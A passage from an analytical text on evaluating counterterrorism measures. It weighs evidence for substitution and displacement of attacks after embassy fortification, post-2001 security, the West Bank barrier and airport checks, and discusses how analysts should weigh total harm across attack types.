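An analyst who sorts these attacks by method finds four fewer seizures and four more assassinations, and reports substitution. Sorting them by target instead shows three fewer attacks on US diplomatic targets, because three more killings of staff offset half of the six-attack fall at the embassies. It also shows one fewer attack on other US interests, so an analyst using this method reports diffusion. The one additional attack on a non-US diplomat would be too small a change to notice. Both reports are accurate, but neither analyst has calculated the true substitution rate, which is (3 − 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5.

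The start date chosen for the policy can affect the estimate as much as the choice of categories. Governments usually fortify embassies after a year of serious attacks. If the analyst uses 1985, the years just before the policy include the Beirut bombings, and attacks would probably have fallen from that peak even without fortification. If the analyst uses 1976, those bombings come after fortification and make it look less effective. A study can include a separate variable for each programme, but the effect of the second is then hard to separate from the effects of the raid on Libya and the new laws.

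The choice of database probably matters less here than for hijackings. Enders and colleagues used only records of transnational incidents, but an attack on a foreign embassy is transnational by definition, even when a local group carries it out.

A better comparison would use the date on which each embassy received its protection. The United States didn't fortify every post at once, so analysts could compare cities before and after the work was complete, and with cities where it had not yet begun. They would count attacks on the embassy, on its staff elsewhere in the city and on other countries' diplomats there. They would also count attacks on US embassies that were still unprotected. The competing explanations predict different results:

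| If this is what happened | US staff elsewhere in the fortified city | Other countries' diplomats in that city | Unfortified US embassies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers turned to embassy staff | Rise | No change | No change |
| Attackers turned to other countries' diplomats | No change | Rise | No change |
| Attackers turned to weaker US embassies | No change | No change | Rise |
| Benefits spread within the city | Fall | Perhaps a fall | No change |
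| Terrorism declined generally | Fall | Fall | Fall |

This comparison would separate a general decline from the effect of fortification, which a single worldwide series can't do well. But the State Department would reasonably fortify the most threatened posts first, so the two groups of cities would differ from the start. Attacks on diplomats are also rare. Suppose staff of 100 embassies were attacked 25 times while away from the embassies in the five years before fortification, and fortification then raised such attacks by half. The expected increase would be 12.5, but if the attacks are independent, the difference between the two periods has a standard error of about 7.9 and would have to reach about 15.5 to be statistically significant. The study would therefore miss an increase of this size more than half the time.

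### Nairobi and Dar es Salaam

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Nairobi, Kenya, and Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, and killed more than 200 people. Many accounts attribute these bombings to stronger embassy security elsewhere. RANE, for example, says terrorists looked for softer embassies as those in the Middle East became harder to attack. It cites the East African bombings and attempts by Iraqi agents in 1991 to attack US missions in Manila, Jakarta, Bangkok and Beijing.

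*The Terrorist Threat to the American Presence Abroad* (Howell, Saathoff and Adams, 1999) introduces a consultation that included a briefing by investigators of the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. It reports that the Nairobi embassy stood on a dense city street, where the surrounding buildings channelled the blast, and that smaller explosions beforehand drew people to the windows and increased the loss of life. Security officials had considered both embassies unlikely targets and had concentrated resources on the Middle East and Europe. The paper concludes only that the two embassies "may have been more susceptible" as a result.

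That claim concerns vulnerability and falls well short of showing a shift. The Nairobi embassy would have been just as close to the street if no other embassy had been fortified. Attackers prefer weak targets whether or not other targets have recently become stronger, so the choice of a weak embassy is little evidence of substitution. Stronger support would be evidence that al-Qaeda would have attacked a different embassy if that embassy had been easier to hit. The bombers might instead have chosen Nairobi because they already had people there or expected less attention from the local police.

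The timing makes a simple shift less likely. The American building standards date from 1985, and al-Qaeda formed only in 1988, so the first stronger embassies can't have diverted it from an earlier plan. It could still have compared embassies in the 1990s and picked a weak one, which for the people in Nairobi would be a real form of substitution. An analyst who looked only at the years just after 1985 would miss this effect, but over thirteen years almost any attack could be attributed to the policy.

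Militants were also attacking embassies far from the Middle East in the 1970s. RANE's own list of embassies seized in that decade includes one in Africa, one in South-East Asia and two in northern Europe. A list of later attacks in Asia and Africa therefore can't show that attacks had moved there. An analyst would need to compare each region's share of attacks on US embassies before and after fortification, allowing for the growth of particular groups. Two bombings by one group on one morning would add very little to that comparison, however many people they killed.

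Quiet periods between bombings can also be misleading. RANE observed in 2009 that no attack had destroyed a US embassy for eleven years, and that the public's sense of the threat seemed to be changing again. But almost fourteen years had passed between the Beirut annex and Nairobi bombings, so eleven years without such an attack were not strong evidence that the newer embassies were safe.

Evidence from the attackers about how they chose their target would be more useful than another count of attacks. If interrogations or captured surveillance reports showed that the plotters had studied a fortified embassy in the Middle East, rejected it because of its defences and then chosen Nairobi, there would be a strong case that fortification had shifted the attack. Evidence that they had considered only targets in East Africa would be strong evidence against this.

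## Checking whether attacks moved to other countries or targets

Researchers rarely have evidence of what attackers considered and rejected, so they usually use counts of attacks in other places to infer whether attacks moved. They first have to decide which places to count. A group that could no longer reach New York might attack London, Riyadh or Bali instead, but that change would be too small to notice in a count of every attack in the world.

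### Where a shift should appear

A rough calculation can narrow the search. For each target, multiply the value the group places on a successful attack by the chance of success, then subtract the cost of the attack and the cost of getting there. Suppose two groups in the Middle East each value a successful attack in the United States at 100 and one on the nearby US embassy at 50, and either attack succeeds half the time. The attack itself costs 20 in the United States and 15 at the embassy, which needs no travel. The first group has members in the United States and can get there for 10, while the second would have to spend 40. New security then lowers the chance of success in the United States to 0.2:

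| Group | Attack in the US, before | Attack in the US, after | Attack on the embassy | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has members in the US | 20 | −10 | 10 | Moves to the embassy |
| Has no members there | −10 | −40 | 10 | Attacks the embassy, as before |

Only the first group substitutes, so analysts should start with the groups that could have attacked the protected place and count attacks on anything else those groups can reach. Even these groups may not move, because terrorists may value a target enough to keep attacking it despite much better security (Enders and Sandler 2005, *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*). If the first group valued an attack in the United States at 250, the attack would still be worth 20 after security improved, and the group would keep trying.

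Analysts also have to account for the number of targets. If a war triples the number of American civilians working in a country and attacks on them also triple, the risk to each civilian is unchanged, and the extra attacks may not have been diverted from other countries or targets.

### From rich countries to poor ones, and between regions

After 11 September 2001, many people expected terrorists to shift their attacks from rich countries, which could afford new security, to poor ones. Enders and Sandler tested this with the transnational incidents in ITERATE from 1968 to 2003. They sorted countries into the World Bank's low, middle and high income classes and ran an intervention analysis for each class. Their model allowed for both temporary and lasting effects of 11 September, and controlled for the rise of religious terrorism and the end of the Cold War.

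They found no general shift of attacks from rich countries to poor ones. Between the nine quarters before 11 September and the nine after it, the simple average fell from 33.1 to 26.3 attacks a quarter in low-income countries and rose from 5.6 to 12.9 in high-income ones.

However, the test could easily have missed a shift. For high-income countries, the estimated lasting change was −1.36 attacks a quarter, with a standard error of about 4.7. Those countries had only 5.6 attacks a quarter beforehand, so the drop would probably not have been statistically significant even if the new security had stopped every attack.

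Enders and Sandler make an exception for attacks that killed or injured Americans, which rose from 1.9 to 6.7 a quarter in low-income countries. They also found the increase when they compared the 31 richest countries with all the others. But these attacks rose in high-income countries too, from 0.2 to 1.8 a quarter, and the low-income share stayed at about 70 per cent. This is hard to call a shift from rich to poor countries, since the rich countries had almost no such attacks to begin with.

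The regional results look more like a shift. These are the average numbers of attacks on US targets per quarter, over the same two periods:

| Region | All attacks on US targets | Attacks with US casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Western Hemisphere | 9.2 → 3.3 | 0.4 → 0.8 |
| Africa | 1.8 → 1.0 | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| Europe | 1.8 → 4.7 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Eurasia | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Middle East | 1.3 → 7.6 | 0.3 → 4.8 |
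| Asia | 2.0 → 7.6 | 0.8 → 3.1 |

Enders and Sandler conclude that attacks on US targets moved from the Western Hemisphere and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, where terrorists have supporters and don't have to cross guarded borders. In their model, attacks with US casualties rose significantly and stayed higher in both regions.

The location of the fall doesn't fit this account well, because the Western Hemisphere includes all of Latin America, and security at American airports could hardly have protected an American company in Colombia. The changes in attacks with casualties don't match either. These attacks rose by 6.8 a quarter in the Middle East and Asia combined, while the falls elsewhere totaled less than 0.6. Al-Qaeda would probably have tried more attacks in the United States after 2001 than before, so the new security may have prevented more attacks than past figures suggest.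 But it would have had to prevent several casualty attacks every quarter to account for the whole rise.

The wars are another possible explanation for the rise, because they brought many more Americans within reach of local groups. ITERATE leaves out roadside bombs against the occupying troops in Iraq but includes the kidnapping of foreign workers there. Gaibulloev and Sandler examined 52 religious extremist groups that appeared between 2001 and 2006 and found that 23 of them emerged in Iraq after the invasion. Groups that formed in Iraq in 2003 had not attacked in the West before, so they could not have moved their attacks from there. But the invasion could have affected only the last three of the nine quarters, so it explains at most part of the rise.

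### Attacks on Americans at home and abroad

Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, came to a different conclusion. They applied a VAR to two series from GTD records for 1994 to 2013, attacks within the United States and attacks on US targets abroad. If the new security had pushed attacks overseas, domestic attacks should have fallen after 11 September and attacks abroad should have risen. Both fell significantly. However, Townsend (2017), in *UHCL faculty research briefs*, quotes them as calling the cumulative effect "short-lived" and saying that the pattern "could be much more convincing".

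Güler and Demir (2024) reached a similar result in a later analysis, *How Effective Are the Post-9/11 U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, using monthly GTD figures from July 1981 to December 2020. They found that, outside the United States, the trends in successful attacks on American targets and in victims both fell significantly. This support is only partly independent because both studies use the same database.

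The early rise that Enders and Sandler found is compatible with a longer decline. Their data stop in 2003, and according to the American Economic Association's summary of Gaibulloev and Sandler's review, attacks on US interests have fallen a great deal since then. Americans were the target of 32 per cent of transnational attacks from 1968 to 2001, 27.2 per cent afterwards, and 15.3 per cent from 2013 to 2016. Some attacks could therefore have moved abroad in 2002 and 2003 without showing up in a twelve-year average.

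Hsu and colleagues attribute the lack of displacement to distance. Most foreign groups that hate the United States are fighting local conflicts, mainly against other targets, and only a handful have ever carried out operations in another country, so making America harder to attack changed little for them. *Trajectories of Terrorism*, a study of foreign groups that attacked US targets between 1970 and 2004, supports this explanation. It found that more than 90 per cent of those groups' attacks on non-American targets were domestic.

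This explains why attacks abroad did not rise, but it doesn't explain why they fell. Most foreign groups would be like the second group in the example, which goes on attacking the embassy exactly as before. Something else must have reduced attacks on Americans abroad, and there are several candidates:

- **Losses.** The campaign against al-Qaeda's bases and finances left it with fewer resources for attacks anywhere.
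- **Protection abroad.** The United States also improved security at its embassies and bases, so it may have hardened both sets of targets at once.
- **A general decline.** An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, reports that terrorism fell markedly after 2002 in countries without a civil war.
- **Changes in the database.** The GTD's counts for 1991 to 1997, which are probably inflated, cover four of the years before the policy.

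The last of these could be large. Suppose the true number of attacks on Americans abroad was 20 a quarter throughout. With the correction factor of 0.52 that Enders and colleagues suggest, the GTD would show about 38 a quarter from 1994 to 1997 and 20 from 1998 on. The average before 11 September would be about 29.5, so an analyst using the raw counts would report a fall of a third even though the true number had stayed the same.

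A general decline can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on Americans also fell as a share of all transnational attacks. That share may have fallen partly because attacks on other nationalities rose. The best way to separate these causes would be to follow the few groups that had operated far from home before 2001. If they lost people and money, their attacks on all nationalities should have fallen. If the cause was better protection of Americans, these groups should have attacked Americans less often and other nationalities at least as often as before.

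None of this shows whether Americans abroad became safer, because *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020) found that the share of attacks there that were fatal rose.

### From officials and soldiers to businesses and private people

Attackers can also stay in the same city and choose a different victim. In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, Brandt and Sandler (2010) divided the targets of transnational attacks into officials, the military, businesses and private parties, meaning people with no official role. They used Poisson changepoint models, which suit small counts better than models based on the normal distribution, and found that terrorists moved towards businesses and private parties as governments protected officials and soldiers better.

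A move from embassies to private targets is plausible because attackers would have to change little. A cell that has watched an embassy can bomb a hotel on the next street with the same people and explosives. Governments also can't protect private people the way they protect an embassy, because there are too many people spread over too many places.

Brandt and Sandler attribute part of the change to terrorists' preferences and sponsors, as well as to hardening. Religious groups that wanted many casualties replaced left-wing groups that had mostly attacked representatives of the state. The religious groups would probably have attacked crowds even if embassies had stayed unguarded. The timing fits a long-term change better than a reaction to 11 September, because private parties had already become the favourite target by 1999.

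Readers should also check whether a study reports the number of attacks or each target's share of them. If attacks on officials and soldiers fall from 40 a year to 20 while attacks on private people stay at 20, the share aimed at private people rises from a third to a half even though no attacks moved.

### The West Bank barrier

In the second quarter of 2002, during the Palestinian uprising known as the Second Intifada, Israel began building a barrier between itself and the West Bank to keep out suicide bombers. The first section began operating in early 2003. By the end of 2009 Israel had completed about 495 of a planned 560 kilometres, mostly a fence with sensors, ditches and patrol roads.

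*The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) uses unusually detailed data to test the effects of the West Bank barrier. The Israel Security Agency provided records of 17,706 attacks from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011, including the barrier segment nearest to each. The GTD has only 1,236 attacks for the same years, even including those from Gaza. Of the attacks in the agency's records, 3,296 were on the Israeli side of the barrier and 14,410 on the Palestinian side, where most of the targets were also Israeli.

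Suicide bombings in Israel fell to almost none by early 2005, when about half of the barrier was complete, and to zero in the last years of the study. They accounted for under 5 per cent of attacks but more than half of deaths between 2002 and 2006. Deaths on the Israeli side also fell sharply. Attacks of all kinds fell at first, but the model shows almost no long-run change in their number.

The reason is that attacks increased in the segment around Jerusalem. In the other segments, they fell substantially in both the short and the long run. But before the barrier, the Jerusalem segment had about 61 of the 89 attacks a quarter on the Israeli side, so leaving it out excludes about two-thirds of those attacks.

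Perry and colleagues looked for displacement in two places. If attackers had gone round the end of the barrier, attacks should have risen near neighbouring segments that Israel had not yet started, and they found no such rise. If attackers had stayed in the West Bank, attacks on Israelis there should have risen. The estimated long-run effects on the Palestinian side, in standard deviations of the quarterly figures before the barrier, were:

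| Segment | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Salem to Elkana | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Elkana to Ofer | −1.75 | −0.41 |
| Ofer to Minharot (Jerusalem) | +0.97 | −0.67 |
| Minharot to Mezadot | +0.05 | −0.96 |

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. Deaths fell in all four segments, which is good evidence against a large shift of deadly attacks to the settlements. The number of attacks fell in two segments, rose near Jerusalem and hardly changed in the fourth. Perry and colleagues overstate the result when they say attacks fell as much on the Palestinian side as on the Israeli side.

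The methods changed too. Shootings became much rarer on the Israeli side, while firebombings and stabbings increased steadily around Jerusalem. About 250,000 Palestinians live in and around the city and can move freely within Israel, and a firebomb attack doesn't require getting a gun through a checkpoint. Perry and colleagues call this adaptation rather than displacement, because the people who threw firebombs were probably not the people who had organised suicide bombings. Even so, an evaluation should count these attacks against the barrier if it helped to cause them, and the study can't show whether it did.

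It also can't show how much of the fall the barrier caused. The model uses quarter-to-quarter changes, so its estimate of the immediate effect, 92 fewer attacks and 54 fewer deaths on the Israeli side, rests on a single change between the second and third quarters of 2002. No part of the barrier was in operation by then. Perry and colleagues suggest that attackers reacted to the start of construction, but the Israeli army had begun a major offensive in West Bank cities at the end of March, and the resulting loss of bomb-makers and organisers is at least as good an explanation.

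The long-run estimate of about 185 fewer deaths a quarter can't be taken literally, because attacks from the Palestinian territories killed 603 people in 2001 and 2002 combined, or about 75 a quarter. The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimated size is too implausible to quote.

Perry and colleagues rule out some other causes fairly well. Police numbers grew by 14.4 per cent between 2000 and 2009, more slowly than the population. The truce at Sharm el-Sheikh came in February 2005, after most of the fall. The security agency's reports of planned attacks did not decrease, which suggests that the attackers had kept their motives but lost some of their ability. But this evidence doesn't separate the effect of the fence from that of the army. Perry and colleagues count the patrols, checkpoints and operations around the barrier as part of it, and argue that constant pressure left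 the organisers less time and fewer people for attacks on either side. In the budget model, this pressure cuts the attackers' resources as well as making crossing harder, which would explain a fall on both sides. A government that built the same fence without the army behind it could expect less diffusion.

There is also some direct evidence of substitution. Amjad Abidi, a leader of Islamic Jihad in Jenin, told Israeli interrogators that the barrier had forced him and a colleague to change their targets. Statements made under interrogation may be unreliable, and this one comes from the agency that was defending the barrier. It still shows that attackers could switch targets, even if these switches were too few or too unsuccessful to raise the totals. The study also leaves out attacks from Gaza, so its results would not reflect a decision by Hamas to rely less on bombers from the West Bank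 and more on rockets from Gaza.

### Radical environmental and animal-rights groups

These groups might switch easily, since they have many possible targets, from laboratories to building sites, and breaking windows takes little skill. Safer-Lichtenstein examined several years of US government action against them in *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism*. Besides terrorist acts, he looked at lesser offences by the terrorist groups and by groups that had never used terrorism, to see whether activists had moved to milder crimes.

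He found no displacement, and after several of the government's actions the lesser offences fell as well. This may be because the measures targeted the people who committed the attacks rather than protecting particular buildings. An activist who fears a long sentence for arson has a reason to avoid any crime that might attract police attention, whereas a stronger lock on one laboratory wouldn't deter an attack on another. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of laws and arrests than about target hardening.

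### The Brussels and Istanbul airports

In March 2016 attackers set off bombs in the departure hall of Brussels Airport, which did not check people at the entrance. Three months later three men attacked Istanbul's Ataturk Airport, where passengers had to pass through metal detectors to enter the terminal. According to *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016), Turkish officials said that guards at the entrance first turned the men away. The men came back with rifles from their suitcases. Two got inside during the panic and blew themselves up, and the third blew himself up outside.

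If the officials' account is right, the Istanbul attack clearly shows attackers changing their method in response to a defence, because the same men tried one way in and then another within a short time. It also shows that a checkpoint at the door can fail against gunmen who are ready to die. The political scientist John Mueller also concluded that, in the United States, queues for screening had themselves become a target. Crowding makes a bomb deadlier. Buchanan and colleagues cite a RAND analysis of Los Angeles airport, which found that cutting the wait at baggage check-in from 15 minutes to one could more than halve the deaths.

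The two attacks can't show that passenger screening moved terrorism from aircraft to terminals unless we know that the attackers would otherwise have boarded a plane. Terminals were also not a new target, since gunmen had attacked check-in areas in Rome and Vienna in 1985. There is no record of anyone who saw the guards at Ataturk and gave up, so the attacks can't be used to calculate a substitution rate. For the same reason, they can't test the engineer Mark Stewart's claim to the newspaper that a deterred terrorist "will just go elsewhere".

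### Capability and distance

Comparing the studies by what the attackers could do and how far away the next target was gives a more complicated picture than either of the research traditions would predict:

| Attackers | Capability | Next target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most foreign anti-American groups | Local attacks | Already within reach | No sign of a shift |
| Al-Qaeda and its allies | Attacks on several continents | Americans in the Middle East and Asia | Attacks there rose at first, for disputed reasons |
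| Suicide-bombing networks in the West Bank | Complex, organised attacks | Israeli settlements nearby | Deaths fell on both sides |
| Individuals around Jerusalem | Firebombs and knives | On their own side of the barrier | Attacks rose |
| Radical environmental groups | Simple sabotage | Many, nearby | No displacement, some diffusion |
| The Istanbul attackers | Rifles and bombs | The same terminal | Changed their method at once |

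Distance helps to explain why the first group had no attacks to move. It doesn't explain the West Bank networks or the environmental groups, which had other targets close by and did not attack them more. In both cases the authorities were also pursuing the attackers. At Ataturk Airport, by contrast, the guards only blocked the entrance, and the attackers were still armed and together. The attackers around Jerusalem didn't depend on an organisation that the army could break up.

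A nearby alternative therefore seems to increase substitution most when the countermeasure leaves the attackers' people and weapons intact. This interpretation rests on a few very different cases and was easy to find after seeing the results, but it can be tested on the next programme. If it is correct, a wall or checkpoint that comes without arrests should produce more substitution than any of the large security programmes described here, provided the attackers have a similar target nearby.

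## Working out whether total harm fell

On the Palestinian side of the West Bank barrier near Jerusalem, Perry and colleagues found more attacks but fewer deaths. Someone who counted attacks would conclude that the area had become more dangerous, and someone who counted deaths would conclude the opposite. To judge total harm, an analyst multiplies the harm weight, *w*, of each attack mode by the change in the number of attacks, Δ*n*, and adds up the results:

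change in harm = Σᵢ wᵢ × Δnᵢ

A negative total means that harm fell. Each Δ*n* should be the difference from what would have happened without the countermeasure.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a countermeasure prevents *F* attacks of one mode, and attacks of other modes rise by *s* × *F*. Harm falls if

w(prevented attack) ÷ w(added attack) > s

The substitution rate is therefore also a break-even ratio. At a rate of 0.5, the measure reduces harm if a prevented attack would have done more than half the damage of an added one.

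The pooled airport figures from Lum and colleagues are too weak to establish whether total harm fell, but they illustrate the calculation. They give 6.25 fewer hijackings and about 6.8 more events of other kinds in each period. On these figures, total harm would have fallen only if a prevented hijacking would have done, on average, more than about 1.09 times as much damage as an added event (6.8 ÷ 6.25).

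That ratio has a wide margin of error, because the confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 1.4 for the fall in hijackings and 1.6 for the rise in other events. If the two estimates are independent, the fall in total harm is statistically significant only if a hijacking does at least 2.2 times the damage of another event, and a rise is significant only if it does about half as much damage or less. Between those values, the estimates are consistent with either a fall or a rise in total harm.

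The true ratio is probably well below 1.09, because most hijackers were not terrorists. By Dugan and colleagues' best estimates, terrorists would have committed only about 11 per cent of the hijackings that the measures of early 1973 prevented. If each terrorist hijacking prevented led to one other attack, the new attacks would have to do almost nine times the damage of an average hijacking to cancel the benefit. Many hijackers' motives are unknown, so the terrorists' share may be higher, but even if it were twice as high, the new attacks would have to do more than four times the damage.

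### What to count as harm

The weights depend on which kinds of damage the analyst includes. The averages per attack below are invented, but the changes per period use the pooled counts of 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.75 more events of other kinds:

| Harm | Per hijacking | Per other event | Change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.4 | 0.8 | +2.9 |
| Injuries | 1 | 2 | +7.3 |
| Days in captivity, all hostages together | 80 | 20 | −365 |
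| Ransom paid | $50,000 | $200,000 | +$1.04 million |

Screening looks harmful if we count only deaths, but very successful if we count only captivity. To combine the rows, we have to decide how bad each kind of harm is compared with the others. If an injury counts as a tenth of a death, deaths and injuries together rise by the equivalent of 3.6 deaths. Excluding the ransom, total harm falls only if a day as a hostage is at least a hundredth as bad as dying. People can reasonably disagree about that comparison, and more data on terrorism won't settle it.

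The State Department's *Patterns of Global Terrorism* (2004) reports that deaths in international attacks fell from 725 in 2002 to 625 in 2003, while the number of wounded rose from 2,013 to 3,646. It attributes the rise in injuries to indiscriminate attacks on targets such as hotels and places of worship. By these figures, total harm rose if an injury is more than about a sixteenth as bad as a death.

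Vision of Humanity's *GTI Methodology* explains how the Global Terrorism Index scores countries on incidents, deaths, injuries and hostages, each with a weight between zero and three. An evaluator who borrows such weights should check what they imply. If a death scored 3 and a hostage 0.5, 80 unharmed hostages in a hijacking would add about as much to the score as 13 deaths. The index also averages scores over five years to reflect the lasting psychological effect of attacks. That is reasonable for ranking countries, but it would make a change in harm after a countermeasure harder to detect.

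Ransom and publicity can cause harm directly and also affect later attacks. A ransom is a loss to whoever pays it and gives the group resources. Publicity can frighten the public and inspire imitators. If the study's counts already include the later attacks, the analyst should not also include their harm in the weight given to the first attack.

Fear is itself a harm and can change what people do. *More Is Not Always Better*, an article on counterterrorism security, cites a June 2017 poll in which 32 per cent of Americans said recent terrorism had made them less willing to fly, and 46 per cent said it had made them less willing to travel abroad. A hijacking that kills nobody can still add to this fear, so weighting hijackings only by casualties understates their harm.

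Averages from the early 1970s also don't reflect how deadly a hijacking can be. Nearly 3,000 people died in the four hijackings of 11 September 2001. If one hijacking in a thousand kills 3,000 people, it raises the average by three deaths per hijacking. With that adjustment, deaths in the invented case would fall by about 16 per period instead of rising by about 3. The analyst should make the same allowance for other modes, since a truck bomb can kill hundreds.

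Whether total harm fell also depends on which countries are counted. Vision of Humanity's *What is the Global Terrorism Index?* reports that deaths from terrorism worldwide fell by 28 per cent in 2025, to 5,582, while deaths in Western countries rose by 280 per cent, to 57. That is about 2,200 fewer deaths worldwide and about 40 more in the West.

### Whether a second choice must do less harm

If attackers chose hijacking because it suited them best, whatever they turn to instead will generally be worse for them, because a well-informed group can't gain by its own standards from losing an option. This also means the substitute should do less harm, but only under certain conditions. When those conditions hold, the weights are almost unnecessary.

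Suppose a group's only aim is to maximize the harm its victims suffer, it has a fixed budget for attacks, and it already knows what each kind of attack can achieve. It will then be doing as much harm as its budget allows. Hardening targets can't increase the total harm, because the group could already afford every set of attacks it can afford afterward.

Many groups don't want to do as much harm as possible. The Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA, for example, sometimes warned governments before an attack. Brown (2015), in *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead*, concludes that such groups gave warnings to limit casualties when civilian deaths would hurt them politically. Such a group's first choice may be a bomb that empties a business district and kills nobody. If better security rules that out, the group could turn to a shooting that serves its cause less well and kills several people.

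The budget may not be fixed either. Suppose a hijacking costs a group 10 and brings it a benefit of 60, while a bombing costs 40 and brings 80. The group prefers the hijacking, which has a net benefit of 50 rather than 40. If airport security raises the cost of a hijacking to 30, the group switches to the bombing. Even if the harm to victims exactly equals the benefit to the group, the harm from this attack rises from 60 to 80, because the group spends four times as much, perhaps by moving money out of legal activities. With a fixed budget of 120, however, it could carry out only three bombings instead of twelve hijackings, and total harm would fall from 720 to 240.

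Groups also don't always know their options well. A group that has never tried kidnapping may underestimate how much money kidnapping can raise, and hardening another target may give the group a reason to try it.

Hardening can also make the protected target more attractive. *Target Hardening and Terrorist Signaling*, a study of aviation security, makes this argument for attacks meant to demonstrate a group's strength or determination. As airport security became stricter, al-Qaeda began to regard even bombs that failed to explode as successes, partly because of the costs they imposed on its enemies. Such a group may never switch to another target. Passengers are still far better off if the bomb fails, so here too the attackers' gains are a poor measure of the harm.

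The second-choice argument works best for groups that want mass casualties and have little money or few people. For other groups, the analyst has to estimate the weights.

### Whether attacks became deadlier

The harm weight for a given kind of attack can itself change. The full change in harm for one mode is

old weight × change in number + change in weight × new number

The second term matters if attackers respond to better defences with deadlier methods. Suicide attacks are one possibility because, according to the Terrorism Research Center's *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* (2020), they do more damage than conventional attacks and require no escape route. The study it summarises, Piazza's *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* (2018), examined terrorist attacks in more than 150 countries from 1970 to 2016 and found that terrorists used suicide attacks more often against hard targets, such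 as military ones, than against soft targets, and that they also succeeded more often there. Foreign military intervention didn't explain the pattern.

Piazza's result comes from comparing different kinds of target. An army base differs from a market in other ways besides having walls, so the result doesn't show that adding walls to a building leads attackers to use suicide bombers.

Hsu and McDowall (2017) tested the effect of hardening more directly. The University at Albany reports that they examined attacks on aviation and US diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001 and found that these attacks did not become deadlier as security improved. However, they measured attacks with at least one confirmed casualty who was not a terrorist. A shooting with one victim counts the same as the bombing in Nairobi, so the average number of victims could have risen without affecting the result. The study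 also covers only the protected targets, and attacks elsewhere might have become deadlier.

In a 2000 study of transnational terrorism as a whole, Enders and Sandler found that an incident had become almost 17 percentage points more likely to cause death or injury. They linked the increase since late 1991 mainly to the growth of religious terrorism, which was not caused by countermeasures such as metal detectors and embassy walls.

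As with attacks on different kinds of target, a higher share isn't the same as a higher number, because the total may have fallen.

Hsu and colleagues (2020) found that the share of attacks on US targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 per cent before October 2001 to about 64 per cent afterwards. Excluding attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, the share rose by 18 percentage points instead of 41, which was still statistically significant.

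The number of fatal attacks is the total number of attacks multiplied by the share that are fatal. With that share rising from 23 to 64 per cent, fatal attacks would have fallen only if the new total was less than 36 per cent (0.23 ÷ 0.64) of the old one, a drop of more than about 64 per cent. If the share outside Iraq and Afghanistan also started at about 23 per cent and rose to 41, total attacks there would have had to fall by more than about 44 per cent.

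Hsu and colleagues had earlier found a statistically significant fall in attacks on US targets abroad, but such a fall can be much smaller than the 64 per cent needed to offset the rise in the share of attacks that were fatal. Other counts differ on how far attacks fell, and on whether they fell at all. *The Year in Review*, from the State Department's report for 2002, gives 219 anti-US attacks in 2001 and 77 in 2002, a drop of 65 per cent, which is just over the threshold. If 23 per cent of the attacks in 2001 and 64 per cent of those in 2002 were fatal, there would have been 50 fatal attacks in 2001 and 49 in 2002.

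However, most of that drop came from Colombia, where oil pipeline bombings fell from 178 to 41. Excluding these bombings, anti-US attacks fell only from 41 to 36, or by 12 per cent. A drop in pipeline bombings can also raise the share of attacks that are fatal without any attack becoming deadlier. If no pipeline bombing killed anyone and half of all other attacks were fatal in both years, the fatal share would rise from 9 to 23 per cent, even though the number of fatal attacks would fall from about 20 to 18.

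Enders and Sandler's regional counts, which come from ITERATE, instead show an increase. Added together, they give 16.8 attacks on US targets a quarter in the nine quarters before 11 September and 24.6 in the nine after it. Attacks with US casualties rose from 2.5 to 9.2 a quarter. On these figures, harm to Americans almost certainly increased in the first two years, unless the later attacks had far fewer victims. The share of attacks that were fatal isn't enough to establish whether fatal attacks became more or less common over the twelve years after 2001 that Hsu and colleagues studied.

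### Backlash, selection and war

Hsu and colleagues interpret the higher fatal share as backlash, meaning that American counterterrorism provoked deadlier violence. The fatal share of attacks on non-US targets did not change significantly, which makes a worldwide trend or a change in the database a less likely explanation. But other things also changed for Americans in particular, so this comparison doesn't establish that backlash was the cause.

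An alternative explanation is selection. Hsu and colleagues hypothesised that security measures might reduce the number of attacks and leave only the deadliest or most cost-effective ones. Suppose that 23 of 100 attacks are fatal, and that security then prevents 64 of the 77 non-fatal attacks but none of the fatal ones. The fatal share rises to 64 per cent (23 of the remaining 36), which matches the published change without one additional fatal attack. Selection therefore reduces harm, whereas backlash should increase the number of fatal attacks.

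War explains at least part of the change, since leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan removes more than half of the rise in the fatal share. War deaths can also make up most of a count of deaths. According to *Eighteen Years On*, an article on terrorism since 2001, jihadi attacks overseas but outside war zones killed just over 140 Americans between 2002 and 2016. Including soldiers killed in war zones with active jihadis raises the toll to almost 7,000, though Iraqi nationalists and others killed many of them. An analyst judging airport and embassy security should leave out the soldiers' deaths, but one judging the whole American response to 11 September should include them if the wars were part of it.

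Some of the remaining 18-point rise could still come from conflicts outside Iraq and Afghanistan. War on the Rocks reports that terrorist attacks worldwide rose from just over 1,000 in 2004 to almost 17,000 in 2014, and that the upward trend holds without those two countries.

There is better evidence that military retaliation can provoke attacks. Lum and colleagues pooled studies of the American raid on Libya and of Israeli strikes, and found about 15 additional attacks per period in the short run (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 27.2). The raid on Libya mostly increased threats, minor bombings and incidents without casualties, and had less effect on hijackings, hostage-taking and fatal attacks, so these extra attacks should have low harm weights. Hsu and colleagues describe the reverse pattern, in which attacks became fewer and deadlier.

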